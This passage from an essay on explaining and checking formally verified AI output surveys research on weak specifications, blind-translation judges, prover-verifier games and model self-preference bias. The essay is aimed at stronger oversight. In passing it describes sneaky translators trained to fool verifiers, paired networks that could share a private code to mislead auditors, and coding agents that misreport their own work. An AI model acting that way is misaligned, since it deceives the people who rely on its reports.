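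Guu adds that even a careful reading goes out of date. A later version of a library can change a definition while every proof still passes, and nobody can keep rereading everything their work depends on. Guu concludes that users will have to trust maintainers to review the changes and explain the consequences. Users of large libraries would therefore still need an explainer, which direct reading was supposed to make unnecessary. This is less of a problem for the roster, because its two rules are self-contained and unlikely to change without the manager hearing about it.

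### How often a passing specification is wrong

Recent audits suggest that specifications are wrong often enough for poor reading to matter, at least in the test problems that researchers use to evaluate AI models.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

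In 48 of the 80, the writer expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean, and in most of the others the writer misinterpreted the problem. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a roster might have the rule that if C is on leave on a given night, C does not work that night. The mistake changes this rule to "C is on leave *and* does not work", so a roster can pass only if C is on leave on all twelve nights.

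People would notice that mistake quickly, because a sensible roster would fail. Other mistakes make a specification too easy to satisfy, and these can go unnoticed because the proof still succeeds. The three AI systems in the audit proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications. Comparing specifications with one another exposed far more of the flaws than trying to prove programs correct did.

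Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five mathematics collections. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, a machine could certify the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, so anything follows from them. Neither figure is an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless.

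One translation of a textbook exercise dropped the condition that a space has finitely many dimensions. Another kept an inequality but dropped the second half of the problem, which was to find when the two sides are equal. A proof of that second translation would pass and be sound, but describing it as a solution to the whole problem would overstate what was proved.

People can catch many errors in formal statements when the statements are short and they have the original problem to compare. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), people accepted only about 60% to 70% of AI translations of competition problems, while an automated judge accepted about 97%.

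Weak specifications also turn up in real software. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers examined IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating many computers. They disabled the part that prevents the same request from being carried out twice, and the system still passed verification. The original program handled duplicates properly, but its specification had never required it to.

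### Testing whether a specification leaves a choice open

Silva and colleagues built a tool, also named DafnyCert, that looks for this kind of gap. For each permitted input *x*, let *A*(*x*) be the set of outputs that the specification accepts. A specification is *strong* if *A*(*x*) has exactly one member for every permitted input. It is *weak* if *A*(*x*) has more than one member for some permitted input, which leaves whoever writes the program free to choose among those outputs.

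To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a short test that calls the program twice on the same input, then uses Dafny to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies each call using only the program's specification, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification itself allows only one result for each input.

To show that a specification is weak, the tool alters the program and keeps the altered versions that still pass. It then runs them on many inputs until one version gives a different result from the original program. That version and the input form a certificate, which anyone can recheck without trusting the tool.

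One of their examples is a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. The tool replaced the whole program with a single instruction to return 0. On a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0, and both satisfy the specification.

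In a collection of 3,910 verified programs, 3,323 specifications, or 85%, were weak. This rate is artificially high because the makers of the largest source had asked an AI model for a deliberately weak specification of every problem. A smaller set of 218 programs is more informative because human annotators had judged whether each specification captured its task. DafnyCert's certificates show that 51 of these specifications are weak, and the annotators had approved 19 of the 51, more than a third. In the only disagreement that went the other way, the annotators had reason to reject the specification, because the single answer it forced was wrong.

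Some of the 19 approvals may be defensible if the task had several right answers. Even so, the errors lean in the same direction as in the STL experiment. People notice more readily that the right answer fits the specification than that wrong answers also fit it.

By this definition, the roster's specification is very weak, since 6,144 rosters satisfy it. A certificate could use the 4-4-4 rotation as its second output, which would show the manager, without an explainer, that somebody made a choice. This is valuable because hidden alternatives are the distortion that a checker of commentary has the most trouble catching.

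But this kind of search stops at the first difference it finds. It could return the original roster with A's and B's names swapped, which would prove that a choice exists without helping the manager judge fairness. To find the 4-4-4 split, someone has to ask for a roster with more even shares. A weak specification isn't necessarily faulty, because hospitals want rules that leave room for holidays and preferences. Forcing a single roster would therefore be a poor way to repair it.

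### What the roster's two rules leave out

A manager who fully understands the two rules can reject the claim that the checker confirmed the roster's fairness. With a little thought, the manager can also reject the claim that A has to take six nights.

A dropped assumption is harder to spot because the manager has to notice that something is missing from the rules. Knowing about winter flu will help the manager see the problem with "night cover is guaranteed" more than knowing logic will.

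The rules also don't show which roster the generator chose. The manager has to look at the roster itself to learn that A works six nights and C works one. Counting the roster's twelve letters takes a few seconds, but nobody can do the equivalent with a proof of 100,000 lines.

The other passing rosters are even harder to find from the formal statement. The two rules determine which rosters pass but don't list them. A manager who is good at arithmetic might work out how many there are, but would have to think to ask how the nights are split before looking for rosters that split them equally.

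Reading the formal statement doesn't show why a result matters either. A reader who checked every definition behind the Moonshine theorem would know exactly what Guu had proved, but would not learn from the definitions why anyone was surprised that the Monster is connected to elliptic curves. The reader needs someone who knows the subject to explain that.

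## How can a separate model write the explanation?

A second AI model, the explainer, can write the explanation from the formal statement, and sometimes the artifact as well, without seeing the generator's commentary. The generator then no longer determines the emphasis, but the new explanation may still be poor. Readers who cannot judge the generator's account are equally unable to judge the explainer's, so researchers have looked for ways to test its *faithfulness*, meaning its agreement with the formal statement or artifact it describes. Their designs differ in what the explainer reads, what it is rewarded for, and what its text must match.

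### Translating without knowing the request

In February 2026 Midspiral, which builds tools for verified programming, released a program named claimcheck. Fernanda Graciolli's announcement, *New open tool*, describes "the intent gap", the difference between what a proof guarantees and what the user wanted it to guarantee.

Claimcheck uses two models. The first translates the formal statement into plain English, a step researchers call *informalization*, without receiving the user's original request. The second model, the judge, receives the request and the translation, but not the formal statement. It either confirms that the two texts mean the same thing or disputes it and identifies the difference.

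When one model is given both the request and the formal statement and asked whether they agree, the request gives the answer away, as Amster, Baker and colleagues explain in *claimcheck* (2026). This approach is simpler than using a separate model, but it can miss errors. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A model that has read the request may well describe the statement as requiring a sort, but a model that has read only the statement can report only that the output is in increasing order. Comparing that English description with the request then reveals the missing condition, that the output must contain the same items as the input. Developers could tell a single model to disregard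 the request while it translates, but a model can fail to follow that instruction, whereas a separate model that never receives the request cannot be influenced by it.

In one of their test cases, the formal statement differs from the user's request by a single index. The user wants to remove the first element of an array, but the statement describes the array without its *last* element. The blind translation reads "all elements except the last one", and the judge disputes it.

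For the hospital roster, suppose the manager had asked for one doctor on each of twelve nights, a night off between shifts, and fair shares, but the formal statement contained only the first two conditions. A blind translation might read "Exactly one of A, B and C works each night, and nobody works two nights in a row." The judge would find nothing about fair shares in it and would dispute the match before anyone read any commentary.

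But if the manager never mentioned fair shares, the request and the translation agree, the judge confirms the match, and the 6-5-1 split stays hidden. Claimcheck finds differences between a request and a formal statement, and here both leave out fair shares. The manager would still benefit from reading the translation instead of the commentary, since the translation contains no claim that the roster is fair or that A has to take six nights.

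The tool's instructions, which the software-security company Socket displays, list four kinds of mismatch. Each could spoil the rule that nobody works two nights running:

| Kind of mismatch | What goes wrong | What the rest rule might become |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | The statement is true of every possible artifact. | "On any night, A either works or does not." |
| Weakened postcondition | The statement promises less than the user asked for. | "Nobody works three nights running." |
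| Narrowed scope | The promise covers only some cases. | "Nobody works two nights running in the first week." |
| Wrong property | The statement concerns something else. | "Everybody works at least one night." |

The 6-5-1 roster satisfies all four versions, so a checker would pass it every time.

Names can also reveal the request to a translator that is meant to be blind to it. In an example on Socket's *claimcheck* page, the request is that a counter's value is never negative, and the lemma (a small proved statement) is called CounterNonNegative. That name practically repeats the request, and it would stay the same if somebody weakened the lemma. In Amster and colleagues' own experiments, an early version put each test item's name into claimcheck's prompts, and the names recorded how the researchers had altered the items. They removed the names and threw out the results. A generator that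 writes its own definitions can likewise introduce a name like FairRoster, so whoever sets up the explainer should first replace such names with neutral ones and delete any comments.

### How much does hiding the request help?

The developers' notes on Socket report a first test with 36 pairs of requests and lemmas, including 8 deliberately wrong lemmas. Over three runs, the two-step tool gave the right verdict 104 times out of 108 (96.3%). In one run each, a single prompt that told one model to translate first and then compare got 31 of 36 right (86.1%), and the coding assistant Claude Code, given everything at once, got 25 (69.4%). A tool that confirmed every pair would have got 28 right (77.8%), so this test is too small and lopsided to show much.

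Amster and colleagues, who include two of the tool's developers, then built a far larger set of 3,234 pairs in the proof languages Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The Dafny pairs come from short textbook programs and the rest from problems in the Putnam mathematics competition. Some pairs are mismatched, for instance because the researchers negated a theorem or changed a number. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still pass verification. In about a third of the full set, the researchers reworded the formal statement without changing its meaning, so a judge cannot score well merely by spotting signs of editing.

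Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that a set-up confirmed and the percentage of mismatched pairs that it disputed. A set-up that confirmed every pair would score 50.

| Set-up | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One model reads both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and common mismatches | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
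| Claimcheck, but the judge also reads the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck won in every language, but most of its gain over the better-informed single model came from faithful pairs that the single model had wrongly disputed. Claimcheck's rationale is that reading the request makes a model too agreeable, so hiding it should expose more mismatches. On Lean, however, claimcheck caught fewer mismatches than the single model, 88.4% against 95.9%, so the share it missed nearly tripled. This is a poor trade for the manager, because a missed mismatch leaves people relying on a guarantee they don't have, while a false alarm means somebody has to take a second look.

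A variation on the experiment gives better support for keeping the translator from seeing the request. When the researchers let the translator read it, the share of mismatches the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while the judge confirmed faithful pairs at least as often. One would expect this if the translations had drifted towards what the user hoped to read.

The advantage seems to shrink as models improve. Amster and colleagues tried other judges in the version where the judge also reads the formal statement. With a weak judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two-step method raised the Lean score from 54.7 to 82.2. With the strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, it scored within a point of the better-informed single model in all four languages. They also cite an earlier project, Mathesis, in which the single model scored 0.85 and the two-step method 0.65 on a scale that combines false alarms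 and misses. Mathesis used one older model throughout, but I would not dismiss its result, because its faulty statements were real AI errors rather than faults planted by researchers.

These experiments measured whether a judge reached the right verdict, and they used the translation only to help the judge do so. They did not measure what a human reader understood.

A formal statement can also be wrong even when its translation matches the request, as Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) caution in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. Their tool compares the texts clause by clause in both directions. Every clause in the manager's request needs a counterpart in the formal statement, which would expose the missing fair shares. Every clause in the formal statement also needs a counterpart in the request, which would expose an added rule, such as one that keeps C off weekends.

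Even that would not catch a contradiction between a theorem's assumptions, since each one can look sensible in English. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of an entry in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a mathematical reference work. The project's review judged the English translation faithful, but two of the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, so the theorem applied to nothing. The project now also runs a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries the proof again. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

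### Training an explainer in a game

Claimcheck uses ordinary commercial models and relies only on prompts to make them translate plainly. Other researchers have trained a model specifically to write explanations that are easy to check.

The idea goes back to a problem that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a model at OpenAI on school math problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions became harder to follow and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

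So the researchers trained the model in a game instead. One model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, estimates whether each solution is right. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on the solutions collected so far, which makes the verifier harder to fool.

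Over several rounds, the contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They got worse at judging the sneaky ones, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on right answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy from making solutions clearer the *legibility tax*.

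Kirchner and colleagues suggested that separating a model's reasoning from its proof of correctness might remove the tax. Kim and Lee's February 2026 design uses a similar separation. They first train a solver to get right answers, then leave it unchanged while they train a translator to rewrite its solutions.

| Role | What it receives | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The problem | A right answer |
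| Faithful translator | The problem and the solver's solution | Keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier |
| Sneaky translator | The problem, the solver's solution and the right answer | Giving a wrong answer and convincing the verifier |
| Verifier | The problem and one translation | Telling right answers from wrong ones |

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an idealized version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a way of judging and the translators then respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium when no player can do better by changing strategy. They show that this happens exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier fully accepts every right answer from that translator and fully rejects every wrong answer from any translator. The main step is that if the verifier even partly accepted a wrong solution, the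 sneaky translator would find and use it, so the verifier would have done better to judge differently.

The theorem does not guarantee that the explanation makes sense. A verifier that solved every problem by itself and checked only the last line would satisfy it, even if the text above that line were nonsense. The game constrains the text only when the verifier is too weak to judge the answer without it. In the 2024 experiments, a verifier as large as the prover did lead to accurate solutions that were hard to follow, though Kirchner and colleagues suspect a different cause, namely that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

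In Kim and Lee's experiment, the trained solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right. After translation the figure was 56.9%, a difference of about one problem, so the tax almost disappeared. The older method, which uses a single model for both jobs, reached only 22.3%. That score comes from Kim and Lee's own reproduction, which differed from the original in several ways and stopped after four rounds. They acknowledge that the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of its low score. All the models were small and old, with Llama-2-7b as both solver and translator.

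The translator scored 99.8% on faithfulness, which measures only whether the translation ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. The translator's prompt includes that answer and an instruction to end with it, so the score mostly reflects the model's ability to copy a number.

One of their sample problems shows how little this guarantees. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculates 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition that produces it. The sneaky translator calculates the same two numbers and answers 126. The explanations show the same steps and differ only in the final answer, so a reader could tell which is right only by doing the missing addition.

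Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed that the faithful translator's output generally became shorter and more structured. But as the library problem shows, an explanation can become shorter by leaving out a step the reader needs.

Rewarding an explainer for being convincing is also uncomfortable, because in the idealized game the faithful translator earns more for a persuasive translation even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee note that it then plays the same role as the sneaky translator. In the training they ran, they instead penalized persuasive translations of wrong answers, which they could do because they knew the right answers.

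For a verified artifact, the checker has already confirmed that the answer is right, so the manager's remaining problem is the description. An adapted game might have two explainers describe the same 6-5-1 roster to a weaker model, which then answers questions such as "Do the rules force A to take six nights?" The honest explainer would earn a reward for right answers, and the sneaky one for causing wrong answers without writing a false sentence. The checker could settle many of the questions by testing other rosters, so the training would need few human judgments, though it would cover only the questions that someone had thought to include.

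### Rebuilding the artifact from its explanation

Matching a single final answer is a very weak test of an explanation. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) use a stricter one. They reason that if an explanation is faithful, someone who has only the explanation should be able to rebuild what it explains.

They work at the bank J.P. Morgan, on certificates that verification software produces about financial compliance processes. A certificate is machine-checkable evidence that a process does or doesn't have some property. For example, it might list the steps by which a payment can reach a forbidden state. Auditors have to act on these certificates but generally cannot read them.

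A small neural network receives the certificate and writes an English explanation. It can copy the names of states directly from the certificate, which makes it less likely to invent one. A second network receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the certificate. A program that uses no AI then compares the rebuilt certificate with the original. Training rewards the first network for explanations that resemble samples the researchers generated from templates, and for explanations that the second network can turn back into the original certificate.

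The comparison gives two scores. If *F*(*C*) is the set of facts in the original certificate and *F*(*C*′) the set in the rebuilt one, then

soundness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C*′)| / |*F*(*C*′)|

coverage = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C*′)| / |*F*(*C*)|

Suppose a certificate contains five facts and the explanation conveys three of them correctly. The second network rebuilds those three, so soundness is 3/3 and coverage is 3/5. If the explanation also invents a fact, soundness falls to 3/4.

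Rodriguez and colleagues require soundness but treat coverage as an editorial choice. This is reasonable because an auditor may not want to read every state on a ten-step path. The network learns from training examples how much to include for each type of certificate, with more for proofs that depend on a complete list. But a selective explanation can be perfectly sound, so the soundness score would not catch commentary that is true but slanted. To prevent slant, anyone using this design would have to list the facts that an explanation may not omit and require full coverage of them.

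On 420 test certificates, the system scored 90.0% for soundness, while the best of 16 combinations of leading language models scored 76.1%. With its best single setting, the small network scored only 61.7%. The system reached 90.0% by choosing among several settings for different certificates, and in some cases the choice relied on the same comparison program that measures soundness. This is legitimate in practice, because a bank could also run the comparison before showing anything to an auditor. But the result is better evidence for generating several explanations and testing them than for the small network's ability to write them.

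The 90.0% may be slightly too low, because the second network sometimes fails to rebuild a certificate from a good explanation. It could also be too high, because the two networks train together and could in principle share a private code. If the first wrote "can" where it should write "cannot", and the second had learned to read "can" as "cannot", the rebuilt certificate would match but the explanation would mislead the auditor. The template explanations make this unlikely. A second network trained separately would be a better safeguard.

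Rebuilding also doesn't measure tone. The neutral and propaganda explanations of the executive's income both mentioned her degree, so a program that compared only facts would score them the same on that point.

The explainer cannot add anything that the original output lacked. The 6-5-1 roster consists of twelve facts, one for each night. An explanation that listed all twelve would score 100% for both soundness and coverage without mentioning that a 4-4-4 roster would also pass. To fix this, somebody could add the 4-4-4 roster to the explainer's input and count it among the facts that have to survive the round trip.

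### What if only the generator knows the reasons?

The objection to all of these designs is that the explainer had no part in the work, so it has no way to determine why the generator gave A six nights. If the manager asks, the explainer's answer will be a guess, though a fluent one.

Much of what the manager needs to know, though, has nothing to do with how the generator arrived at the roster:

| The manager's question | Where an answer can come from |
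|---|---|
| How many nights does C work? | The roster |
| Do the rules force A to take six nights? | The rules, and one passing roster in which A takes four |
| Does the guarantee allow for illness? | The formal statement, which assumes that everyone turns up |
| Did the generator consider a 4-4-4 roster? | A log of its work, if somebody kept one |
| Why did it prefer 6-5-1? | The generator's own account, which may be wrong |

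An explainer can answer the first three questions from the artifact and the formal statement, and anyone can check its answers. Only the last two concern the history of the search. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining how a model reasoned from making its output easy to check, and note that either is possible without the other.

The same holds for a long proof. An explainer with access to the checker can list the earlier results that the proof relies on and test whether it needs a given assumption, all without the generator's memories. To test an assumption, the explainer deletes it and checks the proof again. If the proof still passes, it did not need the assumption. If it fails, a different proof might still work without the assumption.

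The generator's account of its reasons is also commentary. A model can produce a tidy reason afterward. Coding agents sometimes misreport even what they did, which is easier to report than why they did it. The generator has access to the history but no particular incentive to describe it well.

Still, the objection is sometimes right. The manager may have mentioned, while describing the problem, that C was coming back from sick leave. In that case 6-5-1 was a considerate choice, and an explainer that received only the two rules would make it look arbitrary. The best response is to turn the reason into a rule. If the formal statement requires C to work exactly one night, a 4-4-4 roster no longer passes, and A and B can divide the other eleven nights only 6-5. The explainer can then correctly write that one of them has to work six nights, and the checker can confirm it.

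Some reasons cannot be stated as a rule. A mathematician may want to know how anyone would think of a certain construction, or which simpler approaches failed. Knowing these things is real understanding, but a proof usually contains little of it, so discarding the generator's account would lose it.

Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)*, propose a way to use such an account without trusting it. They treat every reason the AI model gives in defence of its work as a hypothesis. The model has to arrange these reasons as a tree, with the claim that the work is adequate at the top and more specific claims below. Software checks whether the lower claims imply the higher ones and tests the specific claims it can. The user receives the remaining claims as a checklist, and if all of them are true, the work is adequate.

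Murphy and colleagues give the example of a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. Software can confirm that a higher risk score never leads to a milder decision. It can also confirm that the program's stated reasons come from a fixed set of seven phrases, so the engineer needs to read only those seven to decide whether any sounds accusatory. Software cannot determine whether the weights for different risks reflect good practice, so that question goes on the checklist. The paper describes work in progress and reports no tests, so we don't yet know whether busy engineers would work through such a list or tick off the items without checking them.

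For the roster, the claim that C is coming back from sick leave would go on the checklist, and the manager could settle it with a phone call.

It seems sensible for the explainer to write its account before it reads the generator's, and for the manager to read the explainer's account first too. Some evidence supports this order. In the product experiment by Wang and colleagues, a slanted summary moved people's attitudes less than half as far when they had already read real reviews. Amster and colleagues found something similar in models, where translations exposed fewer mismatches once the models had read what the user wanted.

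The generator's account could then carry a label such as "Written by the model that made this roster. Nobody has checked it." Neither experiment tested a label like that. Putting the slanted summary second weakened its effect, but it still swayed readers. This order also has a drawback. A manager in a hurry will stop after the first account, and if C's sick leave appears only in the second, the manager may send back a correct roster.

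## How reliable is the separate model, and how independent?

A manager who reads the explainer's account relies on the explainer to interpret the roster and its rules correctly. Neither a weak model nor a strong one is a safe choice. A small, weak model is easy to test thoroughly and less capable of carrying out a hidden plan, but it may misread the artifact. A model as strong as the generator will misread it less often, but may share the generator's errors or aims. A weak model might still manage an easier job, such as judging a debate between stronger models, but an explainer has to read the artifact itself.

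### How often models miss a mismatch

Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured misreading in *LeanReviewBench*, a collection of 197 test cases from 18 real Lean projects. Each case includes a mathematical claim in ordinary language, the Lean code meant to express it, and the project definitions that the code relies on. The code matches the claim in 87 cases and does not in the other 110.

The project later repaired one mismatch, in a theorem about the running total of random steps. The Lean version assumed that each step is exactly predictable before it happens and has a predicted average of zero. A step that meets both assumptions must be zero, so the theorem covered only totals that never change.

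Six models each judged every case twice, once with a short "direct" prompt for only a verdict and once with a longer prompt, named ReForm, with instructions to analyze the claim and the code separately, compare them, and list every difference.

With the direct prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 82.7% of the cases right. It rejected 101 cases, of which 89 were real mismatches, so its *precision*, the share of its rejections that were correct, was 88.1%. It caught 89 of the 110 real mismatches, a *recall* of 80.9%, and passed the other 21 as faithful.

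| Model | Direct: accuracy | Direct: recall | Direct: precision | ReForm: accuracy | ReForm: recall | ReForm: precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.7% | 80.9% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 92.7% | 72.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 55.5% | 87.1% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 86.3% |
| Jev 1.14 | 64.5% | 48.2% | 82.8% | 65.0% | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 61.4% | 42.6% | 82.1% | 65.0% | 55.6% | 80.0% |
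| Qwen3.8 27B | 60.9% | 65.2% | 79.5% | 53.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.2% | 21.2% | 71.0% | 13.7% | 57.7% | 78.9% |

A missing or garbled verdict counts against accuracy but does not affect the other two measures. This explains the strange last row, where Gemma 4 E4B returned only 42 usable verdicts with the longer prompt.

Gemma 4 E4B is the smallest general-purpose model in the table, and its results show the danger of a weak explainer. It scored 49.2%, while a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 55.8%. With the direct prompt, Gemma approved 157 of the 188 cases on which it gave a usable verdict, and 82 of those approvals were wrong. A small model might handle the roster's two rules, which are far simpler than these theorems, but its approval of serious mathematics would be almost no evidence that the mathematics is correct.

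Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a missed mismatch is worse than a false alarm because it leaves people with a false guarantee. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the longer prompt reduced missed mismatches from 21 to 8 but raised false alarms from 12 to 39. The shorter prompt is therefore more accurate, but the longer one, with 13 fewer misses and 27 more false alarms, is the better choice if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

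GPT-6.1 Sol's score may be somewhat too high because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the labels in the answer key. A person reviewed only the cases where Astra was unsure or where its label conflicted with the one suggested by the project's repair history. If both models misread a theorem in the same way, Sol's mistake could count as a correct answer.

### A right verdict with a wrong reason

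An explainer has to identify what is wrong as well as notice that something is, so Qiu and colleagues examined the reasons GPT-6.1 Sol gave with the longer prompt. The model gave a usable verdict on 109 of the mismatched cases and correctly rejected 101. Its reasons were consistent with the reference explanation in 92 of those 101, so both verdict and reasons were right in 84% of the 109 cases, though GPT-6 Astra again compared the reasons.

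One rejection contained a plain mathematical error. The original claim concerned a finite integral domain, a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication in which two nonzero numbers never multiply to zero. The Lean version required only a semiring, which need not allow subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol noticed this difference but dismissed it, wrongly arguing that any finite semiring of this kind can be made into a field, where one can always subtract and can divide by any nonzero number.

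A system with only two numbers, 0 and 1, refutes that argument. Let "plus" mean "or", so that a sum is 1 if at least one of its parts is 1, and let "times" mean "and", so that a product is 1 only if both parts are 1. This *Boolean semiring* meets every condition in the Lean version. But 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 1, so adding to 1 never gives 0. The system therefore has no −1, subtraction is impossible, and these operations cannot be those of a field, however they are interpreted.

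The Lean version therefore covers number systems that the original excludes. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected it, but because of unrelated doubts about how it defined security. Anyone scoring only the verdict would have marked the answer correct, but a mathematician who trusted the explanation would have rewritten the security definition and left the semiring unchanged.

### Checking explanations of plans

Explanations of plans also make other kinds of claims, such as that a certain step is the safest or that the goal is now out of reach. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests claims like these with a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach and calculates exact probabilities. The "model" here is a mathematical description of the system, not an AI model.

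One of the seven test environments is Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes. For every square, the model checker calculates the best possible chance of reaching the goal and how each move changes that chance. These numbers provide an exact answer key. The best move is the one that leaves the highest chance, and a dead end is a square from which the chance is zero. The software then writes questions, favors those that a formula rates as hard, and grades the answers automatically.

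Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the tiny Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, which is worse than the 51% for random answers. Qwen3.5's scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 99% on the old puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, which it may have memorized. On a task of scheduling jobs of uncertain length before a deadline, it scored 59%, against 53% for random answers. The scheduling task is closer to the hospital's problem than the puzzle is, although the hospital's roster involves no chance.

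The models in this experiment answered single questions in a fixed format and did not write explanations. Gross and Spieker reason that any explanation of a plan is built from facts like those tested, so a model that gets them wrong cannot explain the plan faithfully. But an explainer that gets every fact right could still mislead by selecting facts that make a 6-5-1 roster look inevitable.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

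Suppose the manager uses two explainers, each of which misses 19% of mismatches, as GPT-6.1 Sol did with the direct prompt. If their errors are independent, both will miss a given mismatch 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). If they always miss the same mismatches, the figure stays at 19%.

Real models fall in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but models from different companies could also agree closely. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between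 the two.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for some models having the same developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If the trend continues, models strong enough to read a difficult artifact will also tend to share the generator's blind spots.

Forecasting shows the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of three developers' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

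These experiments involve exam questions and forecasts, not explanations of verified work, and most of the models are old. Still, a manager who gets matching accounts from three different developers' models should not treat them as independent evidence.

### Do models favor their own family?

A model may also be more lenient towards text that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks the other seven gave that answer, because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one.

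All eight judges favored their own work, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When judges ranked both answers from their own family, the average was 1.27. Nobody had told the judges who wrote each answer, and revealing the names reduced the bias slightly. Hiding the author's name therefore doesn't prevent the bias, since the judges seem to respond to something in the text itself.

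In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether models from four older families favor answers from their own family. Each judge saw only other models' answers, some from its own family and some from outside it. The same answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Text from a model in the judge's family was also about twice as predictable to the judge, per word fragment. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the measured family effect by 61%.

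Model family is only a rough guide to similarity. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

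Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are exact. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, which anyone can check by running them. GPT-5 was the most extreme case, about 20 times more likely to mistakenly pass its own failing code than unrelated models' failing code. Most of the other models had ratios between 1 and 2, and GPT-5 was still right 97% of the time overall.

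Some comparisons find little or no bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the models 5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers against a detailed rubric, and neither favored its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, reports that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly lenient towards related models, but not enough to change the overall comparison much.

All of this evidence concerns grading, whereas an explainer mainly describes. The bias matters most when one model checks another's explanation, or when the explainer has to decide whether one of the generator's choices is worth mentioning. An explainer from the generator's own family may treat a 6-5-1 split as normal and not point it out. No experiment here tests this, but it is easy to choose an explainer from another family.

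### What independence requires

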